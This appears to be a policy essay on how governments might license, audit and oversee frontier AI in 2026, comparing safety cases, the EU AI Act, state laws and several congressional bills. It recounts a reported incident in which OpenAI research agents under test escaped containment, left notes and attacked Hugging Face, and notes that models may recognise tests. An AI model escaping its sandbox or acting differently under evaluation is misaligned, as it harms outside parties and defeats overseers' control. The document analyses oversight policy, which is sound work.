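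Requiring companies to prove that their systems are safe also gives them a reason to pay for better tests and for research into how their models work. If they can sell a system until somebody proves it dangerous, they have a reason not to look closely for dangers. A slow regulator holds up the company when a licence is required, but leaves the system running when it can only order a halt.

How much a developer has to prove depends on the standard. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough if the model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $300 billion and might cause a catastrophe costing $20 trillion. The model passes if the chance of catastrophe is 1%, because the expected harm is $200 billion, but fails if the chance is 2%, which doubles the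 expected harm to $400 billion. Whoever applies the standard must then distinguish a 1% risk from a 2% risk of something that has never happened, and well-informed people's estimates of such risks differ by far more than that.

A licence can also apply to the company. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a federal charter for AI companies, modelled on the licensing of national banks. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), Congress would approve companies worth $1 billion or more, and each charter would need reapproval every ten years. Executives would certify their company's safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. An authority can judge a company's honesty and competence without understanding its models, but a well-run company can still build something dangerous. Jayapal would therefore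 also require developers of high-risk systems to demonstrate their safety in isolated government testing facilities.

### What a safety case contains

A safety case sets out a main claim, the evidence for it, the argument that connects the two, and the assumptions on which the case depends. Engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms for decades.

Suppose OpenAI had needed one for the hacking test that led to the Hugging Face attack. Its main claim might have been that the test would harm nobody outside the company, with three narrower claims to support it:

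- The agents cannot reach the internet. The evidence would be a map of every machine they can contact, and the results of hiring human hackers to try to get out.
- If an agent gets out anyway, staff will know within an hour. The evidence would be drills in which somebody stages an escape.
- Whoever is on duty can stop the test and knows when to do so. The evidence would be written instructions and more drills.

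All three turned out to be false. The agents got out, Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did, and staff who had received an alert two weeks earlier let the test continue. A reviewer who knew nothing about neural networks might have found the first mistake by asking what the internal package server was connected to.

A developer can argue that a model is unable to do harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that it would not try. Reviewers can examine safeguards much as they would any computer system, but claims about the model itself are harder to review because they depend on tests, and the model may recognise that it is being tested. The first argument fails as models become more capable, so safety cases will have to rely more on the other two.

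A developer can also write a safety case before training begins. This would have been useful in 2026, because OpenAI's trouble started in a training run. On 30 November, Dario Amodei published an outline for legislation that would require risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Before training, there is no finished model to test, so the developer has to rely on forecasts from earlier models, the security of the training system and a plan for stopping.

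For example, a developer could commit to testing the model after every tenth of the training run, and to stopping if the model could already defeat the safeguards around it. An inspector could easily check whether the developer had done this. It would be much harder to judge in advance whether a tenth of the run was too long to wait between tests.

### Who can find the flaw

A licence requires the developer to build the safety argument, but someone else still has to find the mistakes in it. That check can fail even when engineers understand the technology well. In 2006 a British military Nimrod, an aircraft that had a safety case, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. An official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave reported in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because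 it had flown for decades, and had missed the danger of fuel reaching a hot pipe. The independent adviser had endorsed their work without checking it properly.

Reviewers of frontier models could be diligent and still lack the methods they need. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a blueprint for a federal framework in June and identified this as a central problem. It found that the most important requirements, including evaluations of severe risks and third-party audits, depended on "methodologies and deliverables that do not yet exist".

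Licensing offers a partial answer, because a reviewer can refuse a licence solely because she cannot follow a step in the safety case. She needs to recognise what she doesn't understand, which is easier than understanding the system. But a wrong argument that seems clear is more dangerous than an obscure one, because she may not notice that she has failed to understand it, and a company could use its own model to write such an argument.

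Repeated applications raise the chance that an unsafe system is approved. Suppose such a system comes with a flawed safety case, and reviewers spot the flaw 80% of the time. If the company rewrites the argument after every refusal and each review is independent, the chance of approval within five attempts is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. The regulator could require the company to change the system before reapplying, and show each new reviewer the reasons for earlier refusals.

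### What the enacted laws require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, though this duty has yet to take effect. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. They should stay aware of their tendency to trust a machine too much. An overseer therefore has to predict where the system may fail and check its output, but need not know how it works inside.

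A radiologist can probably provide the oversight that Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires for a program that reads scans, but possibly no one can for an agent that does a week's work in an hour. Read strictly, the article would keep such an agent out of high-risk uses. But oversight measures need only be proportionate to the risk and the context, and in most of the listed high-risk areas the maker assesses its own compliance.

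The Act treats general-purpose models separately. Developers of the most capable ones must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but they do not need permission to release them. The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. In practice the Commission would need evidence of a serious risk before using the strongest of these powers, so the regulator bears most of the burden of proof. The Act also excludes models that a company uses only for research and development before release. This exclusion would cover the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

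American states have mostly chosen to require disclosure. According to *United States*, a summary of the new rules by the lawyer Tam, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which also covers frontier models, takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits of compliance from 2028. None of these duties requires state officials to judge whether a model is safe or gives them the power to refuse a release.

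A compliance audit checks whether a company did what its framework promised. If the framework says that a senior executive must approve each release, the auditor looks for the signature. Good records make this fairly easy, however capable the model is, but a company with a weak framework can pass without difficulty. An adequacy assessment checks whether the framework would keep people safe if the company followed it. To judge that, the auditor has to understand the dangers, so the capability gap becomes a problem again.

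Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes two laws that California Governor Gavin Newsom had recently signed. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which can assess models for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of auditors who check compliance with state law and sets standards for their independence.

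On 18 November Newsom released recommendations that would go much further. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. These measures would make California's rules strict in the sense used here if the legislature enacted them.

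### The White House accord and its auditors

The Associated Press reported that the White House accord of September 2026 covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire their external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. The accord is voluntary, so a company that misses the deadline breaks no law. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei has welcomed the accord but argues that one company abandoning its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public.

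The auditors will start work only about six months after the Institute for Security and Technology found that methods for that work were missing. At first they may be able to do little more than compliance audits, but these would still be useful. An auditor who read OpenAI's alert procedures and then asked what happened after the alert of 27 June would have learned something important without assessing any model.

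Auditors also have difficulty staying independent. Only six companies signed the accord, so an auditor who offends one of them loses one of its six obvious clients. The July version of the FRONTIER Act partly addressed this for compliance audits by barring the auditor and the company from holding a financial interest in each other and barring pay that depended on the result. But the company would still choose its auditor. A regulator could remove that influence by assigning auditors and collecting the fees itself.

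ARI (2026), a letter to the Senate from Americans for Responsible Innovation and other campaign groups, calls for mandatory, independent audits and for standards set by the government, not the companies. The second demand matters at least as much as the first, because without government standards, even an independent auditor may only be able to check a company against its own rules.

### Three bills in Congress

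Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a draft text on 2 December. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The government could also issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. Jacobs describes the emergency power as a targeted one, for models that pose a "serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

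The evaluators would need to know a good deal about each model, and their safety tests would have the limits described earlier. Some of the draft's other provisions require less knowledge of the models. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, could make companies set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on the inputs that go into them, and it could enforce the input limits by counting those inputs.

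CAISI could also require a certain level of "meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. An inspector could check the records for whether a person had approved each experiment, but would find it harder to establish that the approval was meaningful, since people who approve hundreds of requests a day tend to stop reading them.

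Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would create a full licensing system in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations, rather than government staff, would assess the models. Hashim and colleagues say the licence would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach.

The difference between SAFE and MONITOR would matter most when officials were overworked or undecided. Under MONITOR, a model stays off the market until somebody approves it. If SAFE's blocking power works as Hashim and colleagues describe, the Commerce Secretary has to act to keep a model off the market, so indecision would favour the developer. But SAFE covers internal use, which a licence for releases alone would miss.

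The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. It has no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent verifiers. Representative Lori Trahan outlined the revision on 19 November. One change would preserve state laws that protect people better than the federal law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The July version, which she introduced with Representative Jay Obernolte, details how a system of verifiers might work.

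An organisation applying for a verifier's licence would submit a plan with its proposed benchmarks and methods. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would grant the licence only after finding the plan adequate to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. The largest developers, with more than 5 billion dollars in revenue and at least 10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would each have to hire a verifier. The verifier would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would report at least every six months on the developer's safeguards, including those for models used only internally.

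This means the government assesses a few verifiers instead of many models. But officials can't tell whether a verifier's methods are adequate unless they know which methods work, which is the hard part of assessing a model. Under the bill, a verifier would lose its licence if new technology made its methods obsolete, or if it had failed to report inadequate safeguards in a model it verified. The second rule would give verifiers a strong reason to be careful, but the government would usually not learn that it should revoke a licence until something had gone wrong.

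The July version also had a weakness in its thresholds. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the Under Secretary could raise that figure but not lower it. If the computation needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a model that needs 3 × 10^26 operations today will need 5 × 10^25 next year and will fall below the threshold.

Under a ban, officials would not have to review safety cases, but they would still have to decide which systems it covered. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. Their summary defines it partly as systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Because current models are much better at some tasks than others, somebody would have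 to decide which tasks counted towards that definition.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators have support from both companies and legislators. InfoCom reports that Anthropic already works with evaluators who have inside access to the company, and Amodei wants the law to require employee-like access. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, September 2026) calls truly independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions and says that legislation should require them.

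An outside auditor who visits twice a year sees finished models and tidy records. An embedded evaluator could have seen OpenAI's agents leaving notes in May, or asked in June why the test was still running. Embedded evaluators could also enforce timing rules. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors, and Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait itself. An evaluator can check this without understanding the model, but has to be close enough to the work to see whether researchers have started early.

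Access does not guarantee good judgement. The staff who let the July test continue were also insiders. Evaluators who share an office with a company's engineers may adopt their assumptions or hope to work for the company later. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long stationed inspectors at power plants, and it moves them between sites to preserve their independence. An AI regulator could do the same.

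Evaluators also need someone to act on their findings. Under the voluntary arrangements, they can only tell the company, or the public if their agreement allows it. SAFE would make them government staff and let the Commerce Secretary block a release. Amodei's outline would also give the government power to block models, and either public agencies or licensed third parties would do the testing. The outline seems to go further than a draft bill that Anthropic circulated earlier in the autumn. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might have made it legally harder to stop a dangerous release.

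### Would the AI Kill Switch Act have covered the Hugging Face attack?

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July, requires the least understanding of AI systems of any of the bills. Companies would have to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. After a serious incident, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could order a company to do so, with penalties of up to 20 million dollars a day for disobeying. The department would need to know that an incident had happened, but not why it happened or whether the system had seemed safe beforehand.

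The sponsors cited the Hugging Face attack when they announced the bill, but the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in (Virtualization & Cloud Review, 2026). The bill might not have applied to the attack anyway, for two reasons identified by Broadband Breakfast. An incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack came from agents under test. The bill also covers systems that a company offers to others, while most of the agents were running on an unreleased research model.

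The second obstacle may be less serious than it seems, because the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) includes selling to others in its definition of a covered company but not in its definition of a covered system. The system definition mentions only the cost of the computing power used for development, which must exceed 100 million dollars. OpenAI could therefore qualify as a covered company because of the products it sells, and its research model could qualify as a covered system if the computing power used to develop it cost enough.

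The bill's wording allows a narrower reading, which a court might adopt. The bill covers a company only if the company offers "such technology" to others and earned at least 500 million dollars from it in the previous calendar year. If each model counts as a separate technology, a new model would be exempt until at least the following January, however dangerous it was. This reading would defeat much of the bill's purpose.

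The exclusion for testing is more serious. The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing in a controlled environment, and DHS could argue that the environment was no longer controlled once agents were attacking another company. OpenAI could reply that the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. A company must obey an order while it appeals, so DHS could act before the courts settled the question. But a company also has to decide whether an incident is reportable, and it would have a strong incentive to decide that the exclusion applied.

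The bill might have been more useful two months earlier, when an OpenAI team noticed some of the trouble around 26 May. The trouble had begun in training rather than in a test. If it counted as a loss of control outside testing, OpenAI would have had to report it to DHS within 15 days, by about 10 June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face.

Without that early warning, the power to shut systems down would have come too late to prevent the first attack, because OpenAI learned what its agents had done about a week after they did it. An emergency order could still have prevented a second attack. If the 15 days ran from 20 July, OpenAI could lawfully have waited until 4 August to report the first, ten days after it stopped using the research model.

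The July version of the FRONTIER Act dealt with this better. It required developers to report incidents within 72 hours, including loss of control of a frontier model, and had no general exclusion for testing. It exempted deception by a model only in evaluations designed to provoke deception. The Kill Switch Act needs a similar change, such as a rule that the exclusion ends when a system affects anything outside the test. DHS could not make that change itself, because the bill would let it revise the definitions of covered companies and systems every year, but not the definition of an incident.

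### The instruments compared

The table lists the enacted laws first, then the accord and the proposals. The FRONTIER Act row gives the thresholds and emergency power from its July version.

| Instrument | Trigger | Who judges | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Use in a listed area or regulated product | Usually the maker, then the person supervising the system | The supervisor can stop the system; authorities can order it off the market |
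| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | High capability, presumed above 10^25 training operations | European Commission | Can restrict or withdraw a model after release |
| California SB 53 | Large developer of a frontier model | The company, which discloses its framework and incidents | None over releases |
| California SB 813 | Assessment of a model for safety and risk | Independent verification organisation | None; Newsom's recommendations would add shutdown orders |
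| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developer, from January 2027 | Mainly the company | None over releases |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audit, from 2028 | Independent auditor of compliance | None over releases |
| White House accord | Voluntary signature | Auditor hired by the company | None |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Release or internal use | Embedded government evaluators and the Commerce Secretary | Can block a release or order an emergency halt |
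| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model | Independent verifiers and the regulator | Can refuse approval |
| FRONTIER Act | Above 10^26 operations, with stricter duties for the largest developers | Licensed verifiers and the Commerce Department | Can suspend or restrict development in the face of "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| National AI Charter Act framework | Operating as an AI company; release of a high-risk system | Congress or a new charter authority | Can refuse a charter or a release |
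| AI Kill Switch Act | Serious incident outside structured testing | Department of Homeland Security | Can order a slowdown or shutdown |

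## Political and institutional conditions, and the time available

None of the federal proposals compared above has become law. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027, when its current term ends, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In the new Congress, a strict bill will need enough votes to override a veto from a president who opposes it. If it passes, an agency will have to carry it out before the technology makes it outdated, and without depending too heavily on the companies it regulates.

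### What the polls asked

In an AP-NORC poll from September 2026, 64% of Americans said AI had been developing "too fast", according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, gives similar figures, with 67% thinking AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. He adds that four in five, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if that slows development.

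His last figure matches a 2025 Gallup survey. Respondents chose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if that meant slower development, and developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Somebody who worried only about stolen medical records could have chosen the first option. Answers about pace are also weak evidence of whether people would let an official keep a popular model off the market.

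The evidence from the November 2026 midterms is also imprecise. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. That question combines two issues, and a voter angry about a data centre's effect on her electricity bill may have no opinion on frontier models. Wiblin thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth biggest reason for the swing to the Democrats. The polls do show that a politician who votes for AI rules is unlikely to lose her seat for it.

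### The votes needed

Democrats will have 260 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, according to CBS News' *After recount, Democrat Jake Johnson flips Minnesota House seat in major upset*. Two more seats depend on run-offs in Louisiana on 12 December, as Yoon (2026) notes in *Democrats win 260th House seat with another upset victory*. Democrats will also have a 56–44 majority in the Senate.

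Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so a bill that every Democrat supports needs four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, which is 67 senators and 290 representatives if everybody votes. Even with every Democrat in favor, an override would need 11 of the 44 Republican senators, or one in four, and up to 30 House Republicans, or about one in six.

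President Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry and encourages "self-policing". Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 votes in the Senate, since Republicans such as Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn have led some of the efforts to act. He doubts a bill could get two thirds of both chambers unless its sponsors made it too weak to be much use.

The FRONTIER Act shows how strengthening a bill can lose votes. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Representative Trahan might advance her stricter version without her Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte. Democrats also disagree among themselves, and some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special AI committee because it would take work away from their own committees. Congress has also not settled whether a federal law should override state laws.

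Congress can attach AI provisions to bills that a president would find hard to veto, such as the annual defence bill. Trump vetoed one in December 2020, but Congress overrode him by 322 votes to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. For the 2027 defence bill, House leaders of both parties supported new restrictions on chip exports. Wiblin sees signs that incident reporting, whistleblower protection and kill switches might also attract very large majorities. A licensing system has no such support yet, and negotiators would probably drop it first.

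The president can't veto state laws, and Democrats took full control of six more states in November. Congress could still override state laws, but Transformer's *A deal not worth making* pointed out in October 2025 that supporters of a moratorium on state AI laws had failed to get even 50 votes in the Senate. The article opposed Dean Ball and Anton Leicht's proposal that safety campaigners accept broad limits on state laws in return for federal rules on frontier AI. Ball and Leicht expected the campaigners' position to weaken with time. A year later it was much stronger, so predictions about the politics of AI also deserve some caution.

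### Whether it takes another shock

Wiblin credits two events with doing the most to build support in Congress: the Hugging Face attack and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone. He guesses that changing Trump's mind, or overriding him, will take another event at least as shocking.

The last five months give the claim some support, though they also suggest that a shock may not be enough. The attack led to bills, hearings and a voluntary accord, but not to a binding federal law or a change in the president's position. The vote count does not strictly require a shock either, since eleven Republican senators could change their minds gradually, as some already have, especially if they fear losing their own seats in 2028.

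Relying on a shock to prompt regulation is dangerous because the first large one may be an irreversible disaster. Even a smaller one may produce a bad law. After a series of dog attacks, the British Parliament rushed through the Dangerous Dogs Act in 1991. It banned certain types of dog, which police and courts have to identify largely by appearance, and critics have argued ever since that it targets the wrong animals. An AI law passed in similar haste might ban the kind of system that caused the incident but fail to cover the kind that causes the next one.

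Congress did better in 1962. Senator Estes Kefauver had already spent more than two years on a bill to reform the drug industry when Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative sold mainly abroad, had caused severe birth defects. An FDA reviewer had kept the drug off the American market because she found the company's evidence inadequate. Within about three months, Congress passed a version of Kefauver's bill. It required companies to prove that their drugs worked. The problem with thalidomide had been safety, but the rule was carefully prepared and it lasted.

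Wiblin wants people to draft good legislation now because he expects that after a severe incident, many legislators will know little about AI, the public will want companies punished, and the simplest message will be "ban superintelligence". A draft prepared in advance could settle questions that people in a hurry get wrong, such as whether the law covers incidents during testing. It could also give emergency powers an expiry date, so that Congress has to reconsider them when everyone is calmer.

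### Money, staff and access

The UK's AI Security Institute is much better funded than its American counterpart, CAISI. The British government put £100 million into the institute's predecessor in 2023, and by 2025 the institute had a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It offered technical specialists up to about £145,000. Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American institute in 2024. Wiblin still considers proper funding for CAISI the most obvious request to make in the next must-pass bill.

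These sums are small for this industry. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the tenth of the company's researchers who used AI the most in October 2026 each used at least $23,000 worth a day at list prices. Over 250 working days, that comes to $5.75 million per researcher, so two of them would use more than $10 million, although OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its list prices.

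Pay is harder to fix than the overall budget. The ordinary US civil service scale topped out at just under $200,000 in 2025, and leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times that. Some people will take the lower salary because they think the work matters, but an agency hiring several hundred specialists would probably need its own pay scale, as US financial regulators have.

In a recent investigation, METR spent about 11 weeks studying how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. At that rate, a regulator with one team would need 66 weeks to investigate all six companies that signed the White House accord. It would also struggle to keep its findings current. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased models in METR's report, two of which Anthropic finished training around the time of the investigation.

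Neither institute has a general legal right to examine a model. CAISI's predecessor signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave it access to their models before and after release, and the UK institute also relies on cooperation. A company that agrees to a test can usually limit which version the testers see and for how long. Legislators can fix this more easily than pay, because granting a right of access costs very little, but the right is only useful if the agency has people who know what to ask for.

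### When the companies hold the evidence

Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, can happen without bribes. If only the companies understand the product, the regulator has to ask them what the risks are, which tests make sense and what a reasonable safeguard would cost. Even honest answers may reflect what is convenient for the companies. The FAA, despite its decades of expertise, had this problem with Boeing's MCAS.

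Anthropic's reports on automated research show how much depends on the company even when it invites scrutiny. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's own risk assessment from February and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it drew on a staff survey that provided little evidence about overall risk. Anthropic published a second assessment in August. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

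METR, which had access to internal data that few outsiders have seen, concluded that the public version of the August report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's findings before publication. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

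The Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. The second reason is a good one, and a public regulator would have to keep the same secrets. But a regulator would decide for itself what to withhold, and could show the evidence to another agency or a court, so the public would not have to rely on one group's judgement.

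METR accepts no payment for such work, although companies give it access and free use of their models.

The threshold was also open to interpretation. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that it is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. METR's best estimate was that benchmark scores were rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on that report, thinks Anthropic had already met it. Because the limit of 2 lies well inside the margin of error, the outcome is decided by whoever interprets the rule, which at present is Anthropic.

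An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows that auditors can be much more truthful when they are independent of the firms they audit. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In the experiment, the regulator assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had some readings checked. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories polluted less (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*).

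An AI regulator could copy the random assignment and the central fund immediately. The repeat checks would be harder to copy, because a second inspector can remeasure the smoke from a chimney, but two competent auditors can disagree in good faith about a safety case. The method would therefore work best for compliance audits.

### Whether officials could write good standards

Dean Ball doubts that independence and money would be enough. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, written for Hyperdimensional in early 2026, he opposed binding standards for frontier models at that time because he did not believe officials could design them well. He thought an attempt would probably make safety practices worse, and he expected more advanced AI to change what good standards would look like.

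He took financial auditing as his model so that the public would not simply have to trust the companies. In financial auditing, private firms check a company's accounts against standards written by a private body, under the supervision of a public regulator. He roughly estimated, with the help of an AI tool, that audit fees average less than 0.1% of a public company's revenue. At 0.1%, an AI company with revenue of $20 billion would pay $20 million a year, twice what Congress set aside for the American institute in 2024.

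But accounting also shows that auditors can fail. Enron's auditor approved its accounts for years before the company collapsed in 2001, and Congress responded by creating a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. Ball's auditors would also have to assess adequacy without the kind of agreement accountants have on most of what a correct set of accounts contains.

His doubt applies most strongly to detailed technical standards. An official who couldn't design a good test can still require a company to report an escaped agent within 72 hours or to give an inspector access to its records, but she would need to know a great deal to specify which training methods are safe.

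Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) assess disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*. They argue that proposals often do not match the harm they are meant to prevent, and that aims such as safety, privacy and accuracy can conflict. All four methods also need someone in government to enforce them, a limit on which systems they cover, and standards that experts accept, but those standards often do not exist.

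Some of those needs are harder to meet than others. A register of the largest training runs can work with a short list of facts, although it quickly grows if the law defines AI broadly enough to include spreadsheets. Disclosure becomes difficult when someone has to verify a company's claims. Licensing and auditing for adequacy depend most on agreed standards, and a costly licence may protect the biggest companies from competition. If Guha and colleagues are right, a legislature should begin with the methods that need the least agreement and create a power of refusal for the few questions on which experts agree.

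### Early ignorance and late dependence

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. A government can easily change a technology while it is new, but does not yet know what effects it will have. By the time the effects are clear, people depend on the technology and changing it is slow and expensive. In 1900 it would have been easy to plan cities that did not need cars, but few people could have explained why that was worth doing.

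Frontier models make the later stage worse because some mistakes, such as publishing a dangerous model's weights, are permanent. If the third and fourth premises are right, overseers also become less able to judge the systems just as the effects start to appear. Ball's point about better tools is the strongest reason to wait, but it depends on those tools arriving before they are needed.

Collingridge's own answer was to prefer decisions that are easy to reverse. If a government hires 200 evaluators and later finds the danger was exaggerated, it has wasted some salaries, but if it waits until it needs them, it cannot hire that many within a month. Reporting duties and rights of access are also easy to repeal, at least on paper, though repeal may be harder in practice because agencies rarely support their own abolition. A permanent ban would be much harder to justify by this standard if its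 supporters could not say what evidence would end it.

### What an 18-month delay costs

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. If the length of the tasks AI agents can complete doubled every four months, it would grow about 23-fold in that time (4.5 doublings). If it doubled every seven months, it would grow about sixfold (about 2.6 doublings).

The second column below adds six months for Congress to pass the bill, which would be fast.

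| Doubling time | Growth in task length over 18 months | Growth over 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 64-fold | 256-fold |
| 4 months | 23-fold | 64-fold |
| 7 months | 6-fold | 11-fold |

If agents can complete 12-hour tasks when the bill becomes law, they could be completing tasks of about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, when most of the rules start. With the slower doubling time, they would reach about 70 hours, or less than two working weeks. In either case, evaluators whose tests were designed around 12-hour tasks would need new tests.

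The seven-month figure comes from METR's original trend. *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR had already suggested that the doubling time since 2024 was three to five months, though based on only six data points. The article puts the more recent pace at tenfold a year and predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027, as developers find it harder to keep increasing the computation they use for reinforcement learning. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, gives time horizons of about 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours by May 2026. He also reports Cotra's view that 100 hours by the end of 2026 would not be unreasonable.

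Those lengths are for tasks that models complete half the time, mostly in software, and METR's measurements become unreliable above 16 hours. Success in real work lags well behind. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. But the agents are improving quickly. In March they completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, a lower rate than they achieved seven months later on tasks twice as long. This suggests that in OpenAI's own work, the length of task that agents can complete at a given success rate doubles in less than seven months.

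Nobody can calculate from these figures how much the danger grows. A 23-fold increase in task length does not make a model 23 times as harmful, and the increase that matters for safety might come early, late or not at all. The calculation is more useful for deciding how to write the law, which should not specify tests or thresholds in the expectation that they will stay useful for years.

Congress could shorten the delay for rules that need little preparation. Companies already measure how much of their research is done by AI, so they could start reporting it within weeks. Licensing would have to wait until the agency had staff and standards. If it had to license every model before it had reviewers, it could only block them all or approve them all.

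### Whether AI research has become self-sustaining

The delay would do more harm if AI began to speed up its own development. In a METR note (2026), two researchers point out that people use "recursive self-improvement" for very different things. Some mean any contribution by AI to better AI, which has existed for years, while others mean only development that needs no people. The researchers prefer to ask whether the feedback is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps speeding up without more human labour or computing power.

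Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, review the evidence. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, whose employers are trying to automate research. They model the improvement of AI software as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ,

where A is the quality of the software and E the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If AI does all the research, E rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, and slows down if it is smaller.

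The estimates for three fields of AI research average λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. At these values, each doubling of quality raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months, slightly less than the delay in the SAFE AI Act.

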